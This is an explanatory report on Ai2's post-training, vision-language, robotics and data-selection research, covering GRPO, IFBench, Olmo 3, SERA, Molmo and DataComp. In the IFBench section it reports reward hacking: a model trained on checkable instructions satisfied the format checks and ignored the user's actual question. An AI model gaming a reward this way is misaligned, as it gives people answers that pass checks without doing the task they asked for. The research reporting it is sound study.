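Suppose a model writes eight answers to the problem "A baker has 48 rolls and sells 5 bags of 6. How many are left?" Two end in 18, which is correct, and the other six end in wrong numbers such as 43 and 37. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the usual form of the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The eight rewards then have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433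 = −0.58. Tülu 3's reward of 10 for a correct answer would give the same advantages, because the mean and the standard deviation would both be ten times larger.

The advantages depend on how hard the model finds the question:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
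| 0 or 8 | none to reward | none to penalise |

Training strongly reinforces a correct answer when few of the eight answers are correct. If all eight are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. Developers therefore need questions that the model can solve only some of the time.

The program then makes every token in the correct answers likelier and every token in the wrong ones less likely. For each token it maximises

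min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. If ε is 0.2, the value Lambert and colleagues used in PPO, a token in a correct answer earns nothing more once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. This prevents one lucky group from changing the model too much. As in Tülu 3, a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that without the value model, the computer holds two sets of weights instead of three. But GRPO usually needs many more answers per question, and DeepSeek sampled 64. The basic method also rewards bad working that leads to the right answer. If the model reaches 18 through two mistakes that cancel out, training makes those mistakes more likely too. DeepSeek also tried a version that scores each step of the working, but that needs a trained reward model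 instead of a simple check.

### Testing the judges and the instructions

Hajishirzi's group also built tests for parts of post-training that researchers had mostly accepted without checking. *RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety.

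*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced these with harder items based on new prompts from people, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on average. The paper also reported that scores on the new test closely track how useful a reward model is in practice. This addresses a concern Lambert and colleagues raised in the Tülu 3 paper, that a reward model could do well on such tests and still be a poor guide for PPO.

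*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to measure how much trouble models have with new kinds of instruction. The team wrote 58 instructions outside IFEval's 25 kinds, each with a program to check it. One requires a response to contain two statements for every question. They attached the instructions to 300 unpublished prompts from real users. Tülu 3 8B, which had scored 82.4 on IFEval, scored 28.9 on IFBench. Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen 3 32B, two strong models of the time, scored below 50. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to the known instructions. IFBench's instructions may also be harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap, but the experiment with the imaginary people's problems also suggests overfitting.

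The team then wrote 29 more instructions for training, all different from those in the test, and used GRPO with up to six instructions per prompt. Starting from Tülu 3 8B after preference training, it got these results:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Plus GRPO with checked instructions | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Plus GRPO with checks and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

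The AlpacaEval column shows the drawback. One training prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and also required certain words, a minimum length and highlighted passages. The trained model repeated the required words in bold and never mentioned a price. The program checked only the extra instructions, so the model learned to ignore the question, which is an example of reward hacking.

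To restore chat quality, the team had a reward model score every answer that passed the check, adding 1 to the reward if the score was above 7 and subtracting 0.5 otherwise. Chat quality nearly recovered, but the IFBench score fell to 30, losing about three quarters of the gain on new instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues called this a good compromise. From their figures, it looks more like a choice between the two goals, although they tried only one way of combining the rewards.

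They also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts. GRPO led by 10 points on IFEval (89.7 to 79.7) but only by 1.3 on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3). With 300 prompts and a score near 30, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so the small gap on new instructions could be due to chance. Variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than the algorithm. Reasoning may have helped too. A Llama 3.1 base model that the team trained to think before answering scored 54.1 on IFBench, although its responses were also allowed to be five times as long.

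Researchers still use IFBench, but *LIFT* (2026) points out that the benchmark's instructions are about form, not content. They also apply to the whole answer, whereas a user may want a limit on only one paragraph.

### Olmo 3's reasoning models

OLMo 2 reused the Tülu 3 recipe and extended the stage with verifiable rewards, as Walsh and colleagues describe. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues adapted the three stages to a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They included some reasoning traces in mid-training to prepare the base model, then added long, model-written traces to the supervised examples.

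The preference stage used delta learning, in which the contrast between two answers matters more than how good the better one is. Ettinger and colleagues credit this stage with gains that more supervised examples could not provide.

Their reinforcement learning system, OlmoRL, builds on GRPO. It extends rewards beyond mathematics and checkable instructions to code and general chat, where a program can't check every answer. Changes to the algorithm and software made long runs more stable and training about four times as fast. After the first release, the team used the extra speed to train for longer, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

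The table compares it with its predecessor, Qwen 3, and K2-V2, a larger fully open model. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and the other benchmarks consist of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), hard science questions (GPQA), and questions about obscure facts (PopQA).

| Test | OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 Instruct 70B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
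| AIME 2025 | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.6 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 13.3 | 80.1 | 79.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA | 36.4 | 57.5 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| PopQA | 37.2 | 30.9 | 32.2 | 30.7 |
| IFEval | 85.8 | 93.8 | 85.3 | 86.5 |
| IFBench | 36.4 | 68.1 | 57.7 | 37.3 |

A year earlier, Ai2's best model could solve almost none of the AIME problems. Its successor solved more of them than Qwen 3, though it trailed Qwen in code, logic and science. Part of the gain came from the new base model rather than from post-training. Reasoning didn't help with obscure facts, where the score fell. The 31-point lead over Qwen on IFBench is also less meaningful than it seems, because Ai2 wrote that test and had already worked out how to train for it.

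Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days needed for the first 32B reasoning model. Those nine days include some experimentation, because the team ran each stage several times with different settings.

Ettinger and colleagues also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They wanted a clean test of reinforcement learning, because random rewards can seem to work as well as correct ones if the base model's training data included the test questions. The team could compare its reinforcement learning prompts with all of the base model's training data and remove the overlap.

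### Coding agents without unit tests

In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained agents that edit software. Farhadi is the fourth of the paper's five authors. The team had one researcher, two engineers and two advisers, so he was presumably an adviser.

Coding agents usually learn from tasks with unit tests, small programs that check whether a change works. Many code collections have few good tests, and running them at scale takes a lot of machinery. Shen and colleagues did without them:

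1. A strong model, the teacher, receives a randomly chosen function and a vague complaint about it, drawn from 51 types of bug. It explores the code and writes a change, P₁.
2. The teacher describes the change as if asking a colleague to make it.
3. The teacher starts again with only this description and writes a second change, P₂.
4. A program calculates r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|, the share of lines in the first change that also occur in the second.

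If the first change has 10 lines and the second contains 7 of them, r is 0.7. The team can then keep only examples with r above a threshold such as 0.5. This check doesn't show that either change is correct, but stricter checking made almost no difference to the trained model at the sizes the team tested. As with Self-Instruct's faulty answers, the student could still learn the procedure, in this case how to read a request, find the right file and edit it.

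The 32-billion-parameter student solved 49.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and 54.2% when it could handle twice as much text at once. Generating the data and training the model cost about $2,000. The team estimated that this was 26 times cheaper than an earlier reinforcement learning project with equal results, but they based the estimate on fitted curves, not on two finished runs at the same score. The teacher used sample requests from SWE-bench Verified as a guide to format. The training tasks shared the test's style but contained none of its problems or solutions.

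The team could also train a student model for $1,300 on 8,000 examples from a single project, the web framework Django, and match the teacher model on that project. Microsoft has an obvious use for this result because it sells coding tools to companies with large private code collections.

### How much came from other models

Most of this record depends on text from models that other companies built. GPT-4o wrote about 30% of the prompts in Tülu 3's supervised data. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the answers to at least 41% of the prompts, including the chats with GPT-4. GPT-4o also judged the preference data, and only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs for the 8B model came from the set that always included an answer from Tülu itself. Olmo 3's reasoning started from synthetic traces. SERA's examples all came from its teacher model. The paper also gives costs for the z.ai service, so the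 teacher was probably one of that Chinese company's models.

Some of these models would be easy to replace. When Lambert and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B as the judge instead of GPT-4o, the average score changed only from 57.3 to 57.2. A company with a good model of its own could use it as the judge. The supervised answers are harder to replace, since the model being trained learns from them much of the skill that the later stages build on.

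Training with verifiable rewards depends least on outside models, because the model being trained generates the answers and a program grades them. Pyatkin and colleagues got good results by applying it directly to base models, without supervised fine-tuning first. Olmo 3 RL-Zero also skips that stage, but its base model was trained on other models' reasoning during mid-training, so it still depended on them.

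Microsoft's ban on distilling outside models would therefore rule out much of Ai2's post-training data, but the company could still use Ai2's methods and tests. Shen and colleagues give another reason to expect a shift towards reinforcement learning. A model trained on another model's outputs rarely gets much better than that model, so a developer with no stronger model to copy may have no other way to improve.

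## Vision-language models trained on human descriptions

To train Molmo, Ai2's family of vision-language models, the team had people describe pictures aloud. They ruled out having a stronger model describe the pictures, which is a cheap way to get training data. The first paper, *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024), has about 50 authors, including Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna, as well as Soldaini, Groeneveld, Walsh and Lebrecht, who also moved to Microsoft.

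GeekWire reported that Krishna led Molmo's development. His role is clearest in Molmo 2, where he was principal investigator and Farhadi was an adviser. Hajishirzi is not an author of that paper, and GeekWire has not named any of the paper's first seven authors as being at Microsoft. The Molmo work is therefore mainly evidence of Krishna's own aims.

### From a picture to tokens

Molmo has three trained parts. An image encoder turns small squares of the picture into lists of numbers, and a connector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the converted lists along with the question and writes the answer. The team started from an existing encoder, usually OpenAI's CLIP, and an existing language model, either Alibaba's Qwen2 or one of the OLMo models.

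CLIP accepts only squares of 336 by 336 pixels, which is too coarse for small print. A program therefore cuts the picture into as many as 12 square crops and adds a shrunken copy of the whole. CLIP divides each crop into 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The connector merges every block of four patches into one token, which leaves 144 tokens per crop and, including the shrunken copy, at most 13 × 144 = 1,872 for the picture.

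The encoder processes each crop separately, so a brand name on a bicycle could be split between two crops. To prevent this, Deitke and colleagues let neighbouring crops overlap by 56 pixels and dropped the duplicate patches afterwards. In their ablations, a 7-billion-parameter Molmo averaged 62.8 on 11 image tests with only the shrunken picture, 75.7 with crops that did not overlap and 76.9 with overlapping ones. No design choice other than resolution changed the average by as much as three points.

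### Descriptions spoken aloud

Visual Genome's workers had typed short phrases. People who must type a long description tend to mention only a few obvious things, and some may paste in a chatbot's answer. Deitke and colleagues instead asked annotators to describe each image aloud, for at least 60 seconds and later 90, and the recording was proof that a person had described it. Seven questions, such as what the text says and what is in the background, guided the annotators. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model that could not see the image tidied the transcripts into a caption.

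The resulting collection has 712,000 images and 1.3 million transcripts. At a minute each, the transcripts cover more than 21,000 hours of speech. The captions average 196 words, compared with 11 for COCO's. The team also tried adding captions derived from Visual Genome, but these did not improve the model's descriptions.

PixMo, the full set of new training data, has six other parts:

| Part of PixMo | How the team made it | Size |
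|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | People asked questions and corrected a text-only model's answers | 162,000 pairs |
| Points | People named something in a picture and clicked on every instance | 2.3 million pairs |
| Questions from captions | A text-only model wrote questions and answers | 214,000 pairs |
| Charts and documents | Language models wrote code to draw them, then questions about them | 255,000 images |
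| Clocks | A program set watch faces to random times | 826,000 examples |
| Counting | An object detector marked objects in web images | 36,000 training images |

After initial training on the captions, the model trained on a mixture of tasks. Only 38% of the mixture came from PixMo's human annotations, while 32% was synthetic and 30% came from existing academic datasets.

### The cost of refusing model-written captions

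Many strong open-weight models of 2024 were trained on captions from proprietary systems such as GPT-4V. Deitke and colleagues regarded these models as distillations, from which researchers could not learn how to build a good vision-language model from scratch. To measure what they gave up by using human descriptions instead, they had GPT-4o caption their own images and trained a model on those captions.

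To score captions, they used GPT-4o to match statements in the model's captions with those in people's spoken descriptions. Precision, P, is the share of statements in the captions that agree with the descriptions. Recall, R, is the share of statements in the descriptions that also appear in the captions. The caption score is 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both P and R are high.

| Captions used in training | Caption score | Average of 11 tests |
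|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 74.9 |
| ShareGPT4V/o, 158,000 images | 36.3 | 74.9 |
| People, 178,000 images | 51.6 | 76.3 |
| People, 712,000 images | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o, the same 712,000 images | 52.9 | 77.5 |

Refusing to train on GPT-4o's captions lowered the model's test score by 0.6 points. When human judges compared the two versions on 500 questions, the one trained on GPT-4o's captions won 55% of the matches that had a winner. If about 60% of the matches were ties, as in the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only about 200 had a winner. The standard error would then be about 3.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The annotators' pay was presumably the larger drawback, but the paper gives no figure for it.

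The choice of images also seems to matter. Training on ShareGPT's captions, which also came from OpenAI models, worked no better than training on no captions. Even the human captions added only two points to the test average, but when users compared the models, the one trained without them won only 35% of decided matches against the standard Molmo.

### Counting by pointing

Molmo answers a counting question by pointing at each object first. Suppose a photograph 1,200 pixels wide and 800 tall contains three bicycles, and someone asks how many there are. Molmo writes each position as a percentage of the width and height, so a bicycle at pixel (300, 240) becomes x = 25.0, y = 30.0. Its answer would contain these points, in order from top to bottom:

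| Point | Position in pixels | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300, 240 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 960, 400 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 540, 640 | 45.0 | 80.0 |

The number on the last point, 3, is the total. A user can see which bicycle the model missed or counted twice. Annotators can also click much faster than they can draw boxes, which let the team collect millions of examples.

When the model points, it writes more text before giving a number, and the ablations show that this extra computation alone didn't help. PixMo-Count, which the team made, is a harder test than the existing CountBenchQA.

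| Training format | CountBenchQA | PixMo-Count |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 87.9 | 80.2 |
| Points, then number | 89.4 | 86.3 |
| Number, then points | 81.5 | 77.6 |
| Points in no fixed order, then number | 85.4 | 74.1 |
| Random points, then number | 85.9 | 76.3 |

The model performed worse with random points, or with correct points in an arbitrary order, than with no points. A fixed order probably helps the model keep track of what it has already counted.

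### The first Molmo against its rivals

The largest Molmo, with 72 billion parameters, had the highest average on the 11 tests in 2024. One of the 11 was PixMo-Count, so the table also gives the average of the other ten. The last two columns give ratings from people who compared pairs of answers. The first of these comes from the team's own study, and the second comes from Chatbot Arena, an independent public ranking.

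| Model | 11 tests | Without PixMo-Count | Team's human rating | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-72B | 81.2 | 80.8 | 1077 | 1115 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.4 | 81.8 | 1037 | 1113 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 78.5 | 80.4 | 1079 | 1213 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.7 | 78.6 | 1069 | 1187 |

Qwen2-VL ranks first if the team's own counting test, PixMo-Count, is excluded. Molmo led GPT-4o by 26 points on that test but by only 3 on CountBenchQA, and Molmo's training data included 36,000 images made the same way as the PixMo-Count test.

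The human ratings show a similar pattern. On this scale, a model rated d points above another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their matches. The team's study rated Molmo and GPT-4o as equals, whereas the Arena ratings imply that GPT-4o would win about 64% of the time. The study was large, with 325,000 ratings, but its questions came from the same pool of workers that had annotated the training data. Deitke and colleagues acknowledged that the questions included a lot of counting and description, which are Molmo's strengths.

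Molmo did worst on the kinds of tasks its training data covered least. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, it scored 54.1 against GPT-4o's 69.1, and the team suspected that the training data had too few reasoning examples. Adding targeted data could help a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter Molmo trained on the synthetic watches correctly read 68% of clocks in real photographs, compared with 3% for GPT-4o and 79% for a program built only to read clocks.

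### Video, pointing in time and tracking

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video. Annotators described short clips aloud and then summarised the whole video. The first Molmo wrote captions for individual frames, and a language model merged them with the human descriptions. The merged captions average 924 words.

Training on the human descriptions alone gave a caption score of 22.1, compared with 35.5 for training on the merged captions. People mentioned the events but left out much of the visual detail. The older Molmo supplied that detail, which makes the method close to self-distillation.

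Molmo 2 samples video at two frames a second, up to 384 frames, and turns each frame into about 81 tokens. For a ten-minute video, that limit works out to one frame every 1.6 seconds, so a quick movement can fall between two frames.

Each point now has a time and an object number as well as a position. If the model gives object 1 at 0.0 and 0.5 seconds and object 2 at 0.5 and 1.0 seconds, it has tracked two objects, and the first was gone by 1.0 seconds. The same format can mark the moment when a cup falls off a table, or each time a robot grasps a block. To teach the model, annotators answered more than 650,000 pointing requests on 280,000 videos. They also wrote 15,000 descriptions for tracking, such as one that fits only some of the dancers in a scene.

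A video caption can run to 4,000 tokens and a multiple-choice answer to one, so captions would have dominated the training loss if every token had counted equally. For most tasks, Clark and colleagues gave each token in an answer of n tokens a weight of 4/√n, so a 100-token answer counts 10 times as much as a one-token answer instead of 100 times. They set fixed, low weights for video captions and points. In an ablation, the weighting raised the question-answering score from 64.0 to 64.8 and lowered the caption score from 40.0 to 39.5.

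The next table compares the 8-billion-parameter model with three competing models from 2025. MeViS is an outside test of tracking, and BLINK is the visual perception test that Krishna helped create.

| Test | Molmo 2 8B | Qwen3-VL 8B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 69.9 | 65.3 | 73.1 | 71.0 |
| Long videos | 64.1 | 63.5 | 76.3 | 78.8 |
| Counting in video | 35.5 | 29.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
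| Pointing in video | 38.4 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 20.0 |
| Tracking (MeViS) | 62.3 | 35.1 | 23.4 | 42.5 |
| 11 image tests | 81.7 | 81.2 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
| BLINK | 51.3 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 87.4 |
| Human rating | 1057 | 1054 | 1031 | 1082 |

Molmo 2 performed nearly as well as much larger models on short videos but far worse on long ones. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so it probably ranks lower now than it did in these results.

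Molmo 2's lead in pointing is real, but its size is hard to measure. The test has only 181 examples, which came from the same process as the training data. Clark and colleagues tried several prompts and formats for the competing models but found none that worked well. On MeViS, Molmo 2 had the advantage of having trained on the dataset's training videos.

An ablation gives better evidence that the new pointing data taught something general. A model trained only on the team's data scored 60.0 on BURST, an outside counting test, compared with 61.6 for a model trained only on converted academic data, which included BURST's own training videos. On the team's counting test, the first model scored 34.3 and the second 9.0.

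The BLINK results are more awkward for the team because Molmo 2 8B did no better than GPT-4V had in 2024, and the smaller 4B model scored higher, at 57.5. Learning to point at named objects evidently did not teach the model to judge depth or match points between photographs.

### Robots and web pages

A model that can point at a cup has part of the ability it needs to pick the cup up. In *MolmoAct*, Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Molmo to control robot arms. Farhadi and Krishna are among the senior authors.

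The model has to express movements as tokens. The program divides the usual range of each movement into 256 steps. If an arm can move between −10 and +10 centimetres, each step covers about 0.08 centimetres. Before it chooses a movement, MolmoAct writes two other things: 100 tokens that describe how far away each part of the scene is, and a path of up to five points for the robot's hand. In symbols,

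p(d, τ, a | I, T) = p(d | I, T) · p(τ | I, T, d) · p(a | I, T, d, τ),

where I is the image, T the instruction, d the depth tokens, τ the path and a the action. Each factor depends on what the model has already written, so the action can draw on both the depth and the path. A person can also draw a different path on the camera image, and the robot will follow it. Lee and colleagues found this more reliable than rewording the instruction.

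MolmoAct completed 86.6% of the tasks in LIBERO, a simulated test. On real two-armed robots, it got 22.7 percentage points further through its tasks than π₀-FAST, a competing model. But it was slow because it had to write those extra tokens before every movement.

Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2*, addressed the delay in two ways. One version of the new model predicts depth again only for the parts of the scene that have changed. A second network, attached to the language model, also produces smooth movements directly instead of choosing among fixed steps. It learns to turn random noise into a movement. During training, the program mixes noise ε with the correct movement a,

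xₜ = (1 − t)ε + t · a,

and the network learns to predict the direction a − ε. If the noise is 0.2, the correct value is 1.0 and t is 0.5, the network receives 0.6 and should answer 0.8. At run time it starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions to a movement.

People operated two-armed robots by remote control for 720 hours over two months to supply examples. Each robot setup cost less than $6,000. Fang and colleagues report that MolmoAct2 outperformed strong competing models, including π₀.₅, on seven simulated and real-world benchmarks.

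They also retrained Molmo 2 on 3.3 million examples about space and movement, which raised its average score on 13 tests of these skills by 17 points to 63.8. The retrained model beat both GPT-5, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model by then, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on nine of the tests. The size of the gain suggests that Molmo 2's trouble with depth came largely from its training data rather than its design.

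MolmoWeb applies pointing to web browsers. It takes a task and a screenshot and outputs where to click, what to type or whether to scroll, without using the page's code. GeekWire noted that Ai2 released it as Farhadi and the others were leaving for Microsoft. He and Krishna are the last two authors on the paper cited in Ai2's *MolmoWeb 8B* (2026).

According to VentureBeat, the training data includes 2.2 million questions about screenshots and 30,000 tasks that people carried out on more than 1,100 websites. Ai2 claimed the best results of any open-weight model on four web-agent benchmarks. This web agent is the part of the Molmo line closest to what Microsoft sells, because an assistant that can use a screen could operate office software that has no special interface for AI.

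### Human data and borrowed parts

The claim that human data can replace distillation is strongest for image captions. Models trained on human captions performed nearly the same as models trained on GPT-4o captions of the same pictures, so the case for human captions is more about independence from models like GPT-4o than about quality. But other parts of the system still came from companies that don't disclose their training data.

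OpenAI's CLIP is one such part, but it was easy to replace. Molmo averaged 77.2 with MetaCLIP, an encoder trained on disclosed data, and 76.9 with CLIP. Deitke and colleagues wrote that they should have made MetaCLIP their default but had tested it too late.

The language model was harder to replace. The 7-billion-parameter Molmo scored 77.3 with Qwen2 and 74.6 with OLMo. In Molmo 2, switching from Qwen3 to Olmo 3 lowered the average video test score from 63.1 to 59.7, although the Olmo version was also slightly smaller. The Olmo version still relied on distillation, because Olmo 3 had trained on text from OpenAI and Qwen models. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that the training data is undisclosed for Qwen2.5 and for SigLIP2, the encoder in one version of MolmoAct.

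Proprietary models also wrote some of the new training text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code for PixMo's charts and documents, and GPT-4o mini helped write the questions about them. Removing this data lowered Molmo's average score from 76.9 to 75.8. For Molmo 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted answers from captions, and annotators could accept them unchanged. Clark and colleagues nevertheless describe their data as built "without distilling from proprietary models".

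Deitke and colleagues defended their use of closed text-only models. They argued that if building a vision-language model requires another vision-language model, the dependence is circular and nobody can build one openly. A closed text-only model, in their view, is a temporary substitute that an open one can replace later. This is a good defense on openness but a weaker one on distillation, because a model trained on Claude's answers learns from Claude whether or not Claude was given the image.

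The robot projects further relaxed the ban on model-written visual data. MolmoAct learned its depth tokens from a specialist vision program. For MolmoAct2, Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model, rewrote the instructions attached to the robot recordings, roughly doubling the number of different instructions to 146,485. Krishna's group seems to have applied the ban to Molmo itself, but not to everything built on it.

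Microsoft could use the spoken-caption method almost unchanged under its ban on distilling outside models, but it would need its own text model to tidy transcripts and draft answers. Matching Molmo's results would also depend on how good its language model was, because human captions can't make up for a weak one.

### Small training runs

Adding vision to a finished language model took little computing. Molmo-72B needed about 12,500 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and Molmo 2 8B about 12,200. Each run used less than 1% of the chip time for Olmo 3 32B and would cost about $25,000 at $2 per chip-hour, the rate Ai2 used for Olmo 3. MolmoAct's pre-training took 9,216 chip-hours, compared with 50,000 for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5.

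These totals leave out failed experiments, the annotators' work and the training of the encoder and language model. All the Molmo models started from pretrained parts, so they provide little evidence of how the team would train a model on text and images together from the beginning. The team's small models did improve quickly. Molmo 2 8B scored 81.7 on the 11 image tests, slightly above the 72-billion-parameter version of the first Molmo, although some of that improvement must come from newer base models.

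Training a language model on images can also make it worse at text tasks. Qwen2 7B scored 71.8 on GSM8K's school mathematics and 40.3 on MATH. After training as Molmo, it scored 58.8 and 11.5. Adding a tenth of the Tülu 3 text examples to the training mixture raised the scores to 71.2 and 27.5 without hurting the image results. Adding all of the Tülu data helped less, and the MATH score fell to 8.3. A team that wanted to add vision to a text-only model such as MAI-Thinking-1 would have to choose the share of text data carefully.

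The team mixed Tülu text into Molmo 2's training from the start. The 8B model kept its GSM8K score, but its score on a coding test still fell from 62.2 to 57.5.

The small budget hurt performance on long videos most. A short extra training stage with more frames raised a 4B model's long-video average from 64.4 to 67.4, but its caption score fell from 42.3 to 39.9. Clark and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to limited computing power and a shortage of open training videos longer than ten minutes. Microsoft could easily supply the computing power, but it would still have to find or commission the videos.

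## Experiments on choosing training data and trusting test scores

Better data accounts for much of the progress from one OLMo or Molmo model to the next. But a team can't train a full-size model to test every possible data source, so it has to rely on small experiments and on test scores that vary partly by chance. The three researchers have helped study when a team can trust such experiments. The methods also work with private data, so Microsoft could use them even if it never publishes its data.

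### A contest over data instead of models

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a contest that fixed the network, the training code and the amount of training, and let entrants change only the collection of image-text pairs. If one finished model beats another, the difference is therefore due to the data or chance. Most machine learning contests instead give everyone the same data and compare the models they build. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna are all among the 34 authors, but none is first or last, so the paper is better evidence of a shared interest than of what each of them did.

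Gadre's group found about 88 billion possible pairs in Common Crawl, tried to download 40 billion and ended up with 16.8 billion. They removed unsafe material, which made up about 19%, and near-copies of images in the tests. They then drew a pool of 12.8 billion pairs at random from the rest. Smaller pools of 1.28 billion, 128 million and 12.8 million let groups with less money take part. One training run took 4 chip-hours on the smallest pool and about 40,000 on the largest.

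The rules fixed how many pairs each model trained on, counting repeats, but let entrants choose how many pairs to keep. For the largest pool, the training total was 12.8 billion, so if an entrant kept only 3.2 billion pairs, the model trained on each one four times.

The best filter combined two rules. The first used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each caption fitted its image, and kept the top 30%. The second sorted the images into 100,000 groups of similar pictures and kept the groups closest to the training photographs of ImageNet, the object recognition test. The table shows results for the largest pool. LAION is an earlier public collection, and its rule keeps images that have English captions and score above a fixed CLIP threshold.

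| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| LAION's rule | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 63.6 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 65.0 |
| Top 30%, and similar to ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 66.3 |

A model trained on the best 11% of the pool, with each pair used about nine times, beat one trained on the whole pool once. It also beat OpenAI's CLIP by 3.7 points on ImageNet with the same network and compute. Discarding pairs at random never helped, and it did a lot of harm when few were left.

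Part of the gain came from choosing pictures that looked like the main test. The best filter added 6.9 points on ImageNet but only 4.2 on average. On tests that match images with captions, it scored 60.8, while LAION's rule scored 62.0. The filter also depended on another company's model, although the new model never trained on that model's outputs.

A team that could afford to test only on the smallest pool would have picked the wrong filter. There, the CLIP score alone averaged 17.3 and the combined filter 14.4, but at full scale, using the CLIP score alone would have lost the team 2.8 points on ImageNet. However, Gadre and colleagues found that the filters usually ranked similarly across scales, with rank correlations from 0.71 to 0.90, where 1 means the same order.

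A later project, DataComp-LM, did the same for text. Its authors include Jordan, Lo, Groeneveld and Soldaini, who are all now at Microsoft.

### Setting a mixture from small runs

Filtering decides which documents to keep. A team must then decide how much of the training text should come from each source, and the sources keep changing while it works. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method that Ai2 developed for this while it was building Olmo 3:

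1. Train many small models, each on a different mixture, and test them all.
2. Fit a formula that predicts each test result from the mixture.
3. Calculate which mixture has the best predicted average.

The small models had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens each. Models this small get almost every hard question wrong, so the team did not count correct answers. It measured how improbable the model found the correct answer, in bits per byte of text. A lower number is better. For each test i, the formula is

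fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ₁p₁ + … + Aᵢₘpₘ),

where p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the m sources, and the fit supplies cᵢ and the A values. Take a coding test with two sources, code and web pages, and suppose the fit gives c = 0.5, A = −1.2 for code and A = −0.4 for web pages. An even split predicts 0.5 + exp(−0.8) = 0.95 bits per byte. With 80% code the prediction improves to 0.5 + exp(−1.04) = 0.85. A test of general knowledge would pull the other way, and the program looks for the best compromise over 52 tests.

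The number of small runs needed grew in proportion to the number of sources. Chen's group recommends at least 3(m + 1) runs for m sources, which is 75 runs for 24 sources. To check whether the small models were large enough to be useful, the group compared how the mixtures ranked with small models and with 1-billion-parameter models. The correlation between the rankings was 0.90 for 30-million-parameter models but only 0.73 for 1-million-parameter models.

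Without a limit, the calculation may ask for more of a good source than exists. The program would then have to repeat the same text many times, which eventually makes the model worse. Olmix therefore requires

pⱼ ≤ k · Nⱼ / R,

where Nⱼ is the number of tokens in source j, R is the length of the training run in tokens and k is the number of repeats allowed. If a run uses 1 trillion tokens, a source has 20 billion and k is 4, that source can supply at most 4 × 20 / 1,000, or 8%, of the mixture. The limit worked best when the team applied it only in the final calculation and let the small models try impossible mixtures too, probably because they then covered a wider range.

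The mixture with the best prediction was not the best in practice. The formula has errors, and a program that searches for the lowest prediction tends to pick mixtures for which the formula is too optimistic. Adding a penalty for moving far from the sources' natural proportions led to mixtures with worse predictions, but the 1-billion-parameter models trained on them were better.

### Reusing an old mixture

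To avoid repeating the whole search each time a team adds or replaces a source, Chen and colleagues keep the proportions among the unchanged sources and treat them as one block. Suppose three sources have shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and a fourth arrives. The program only has to divide the mixture between the old block and the new source. If the block gets 0.4 and the new source gets 0.6, each old share is multiplied by 0.4, so the final shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. By the 3(m + 1) rule, this takes 9 small runs, compared with 15 for four separate sources.

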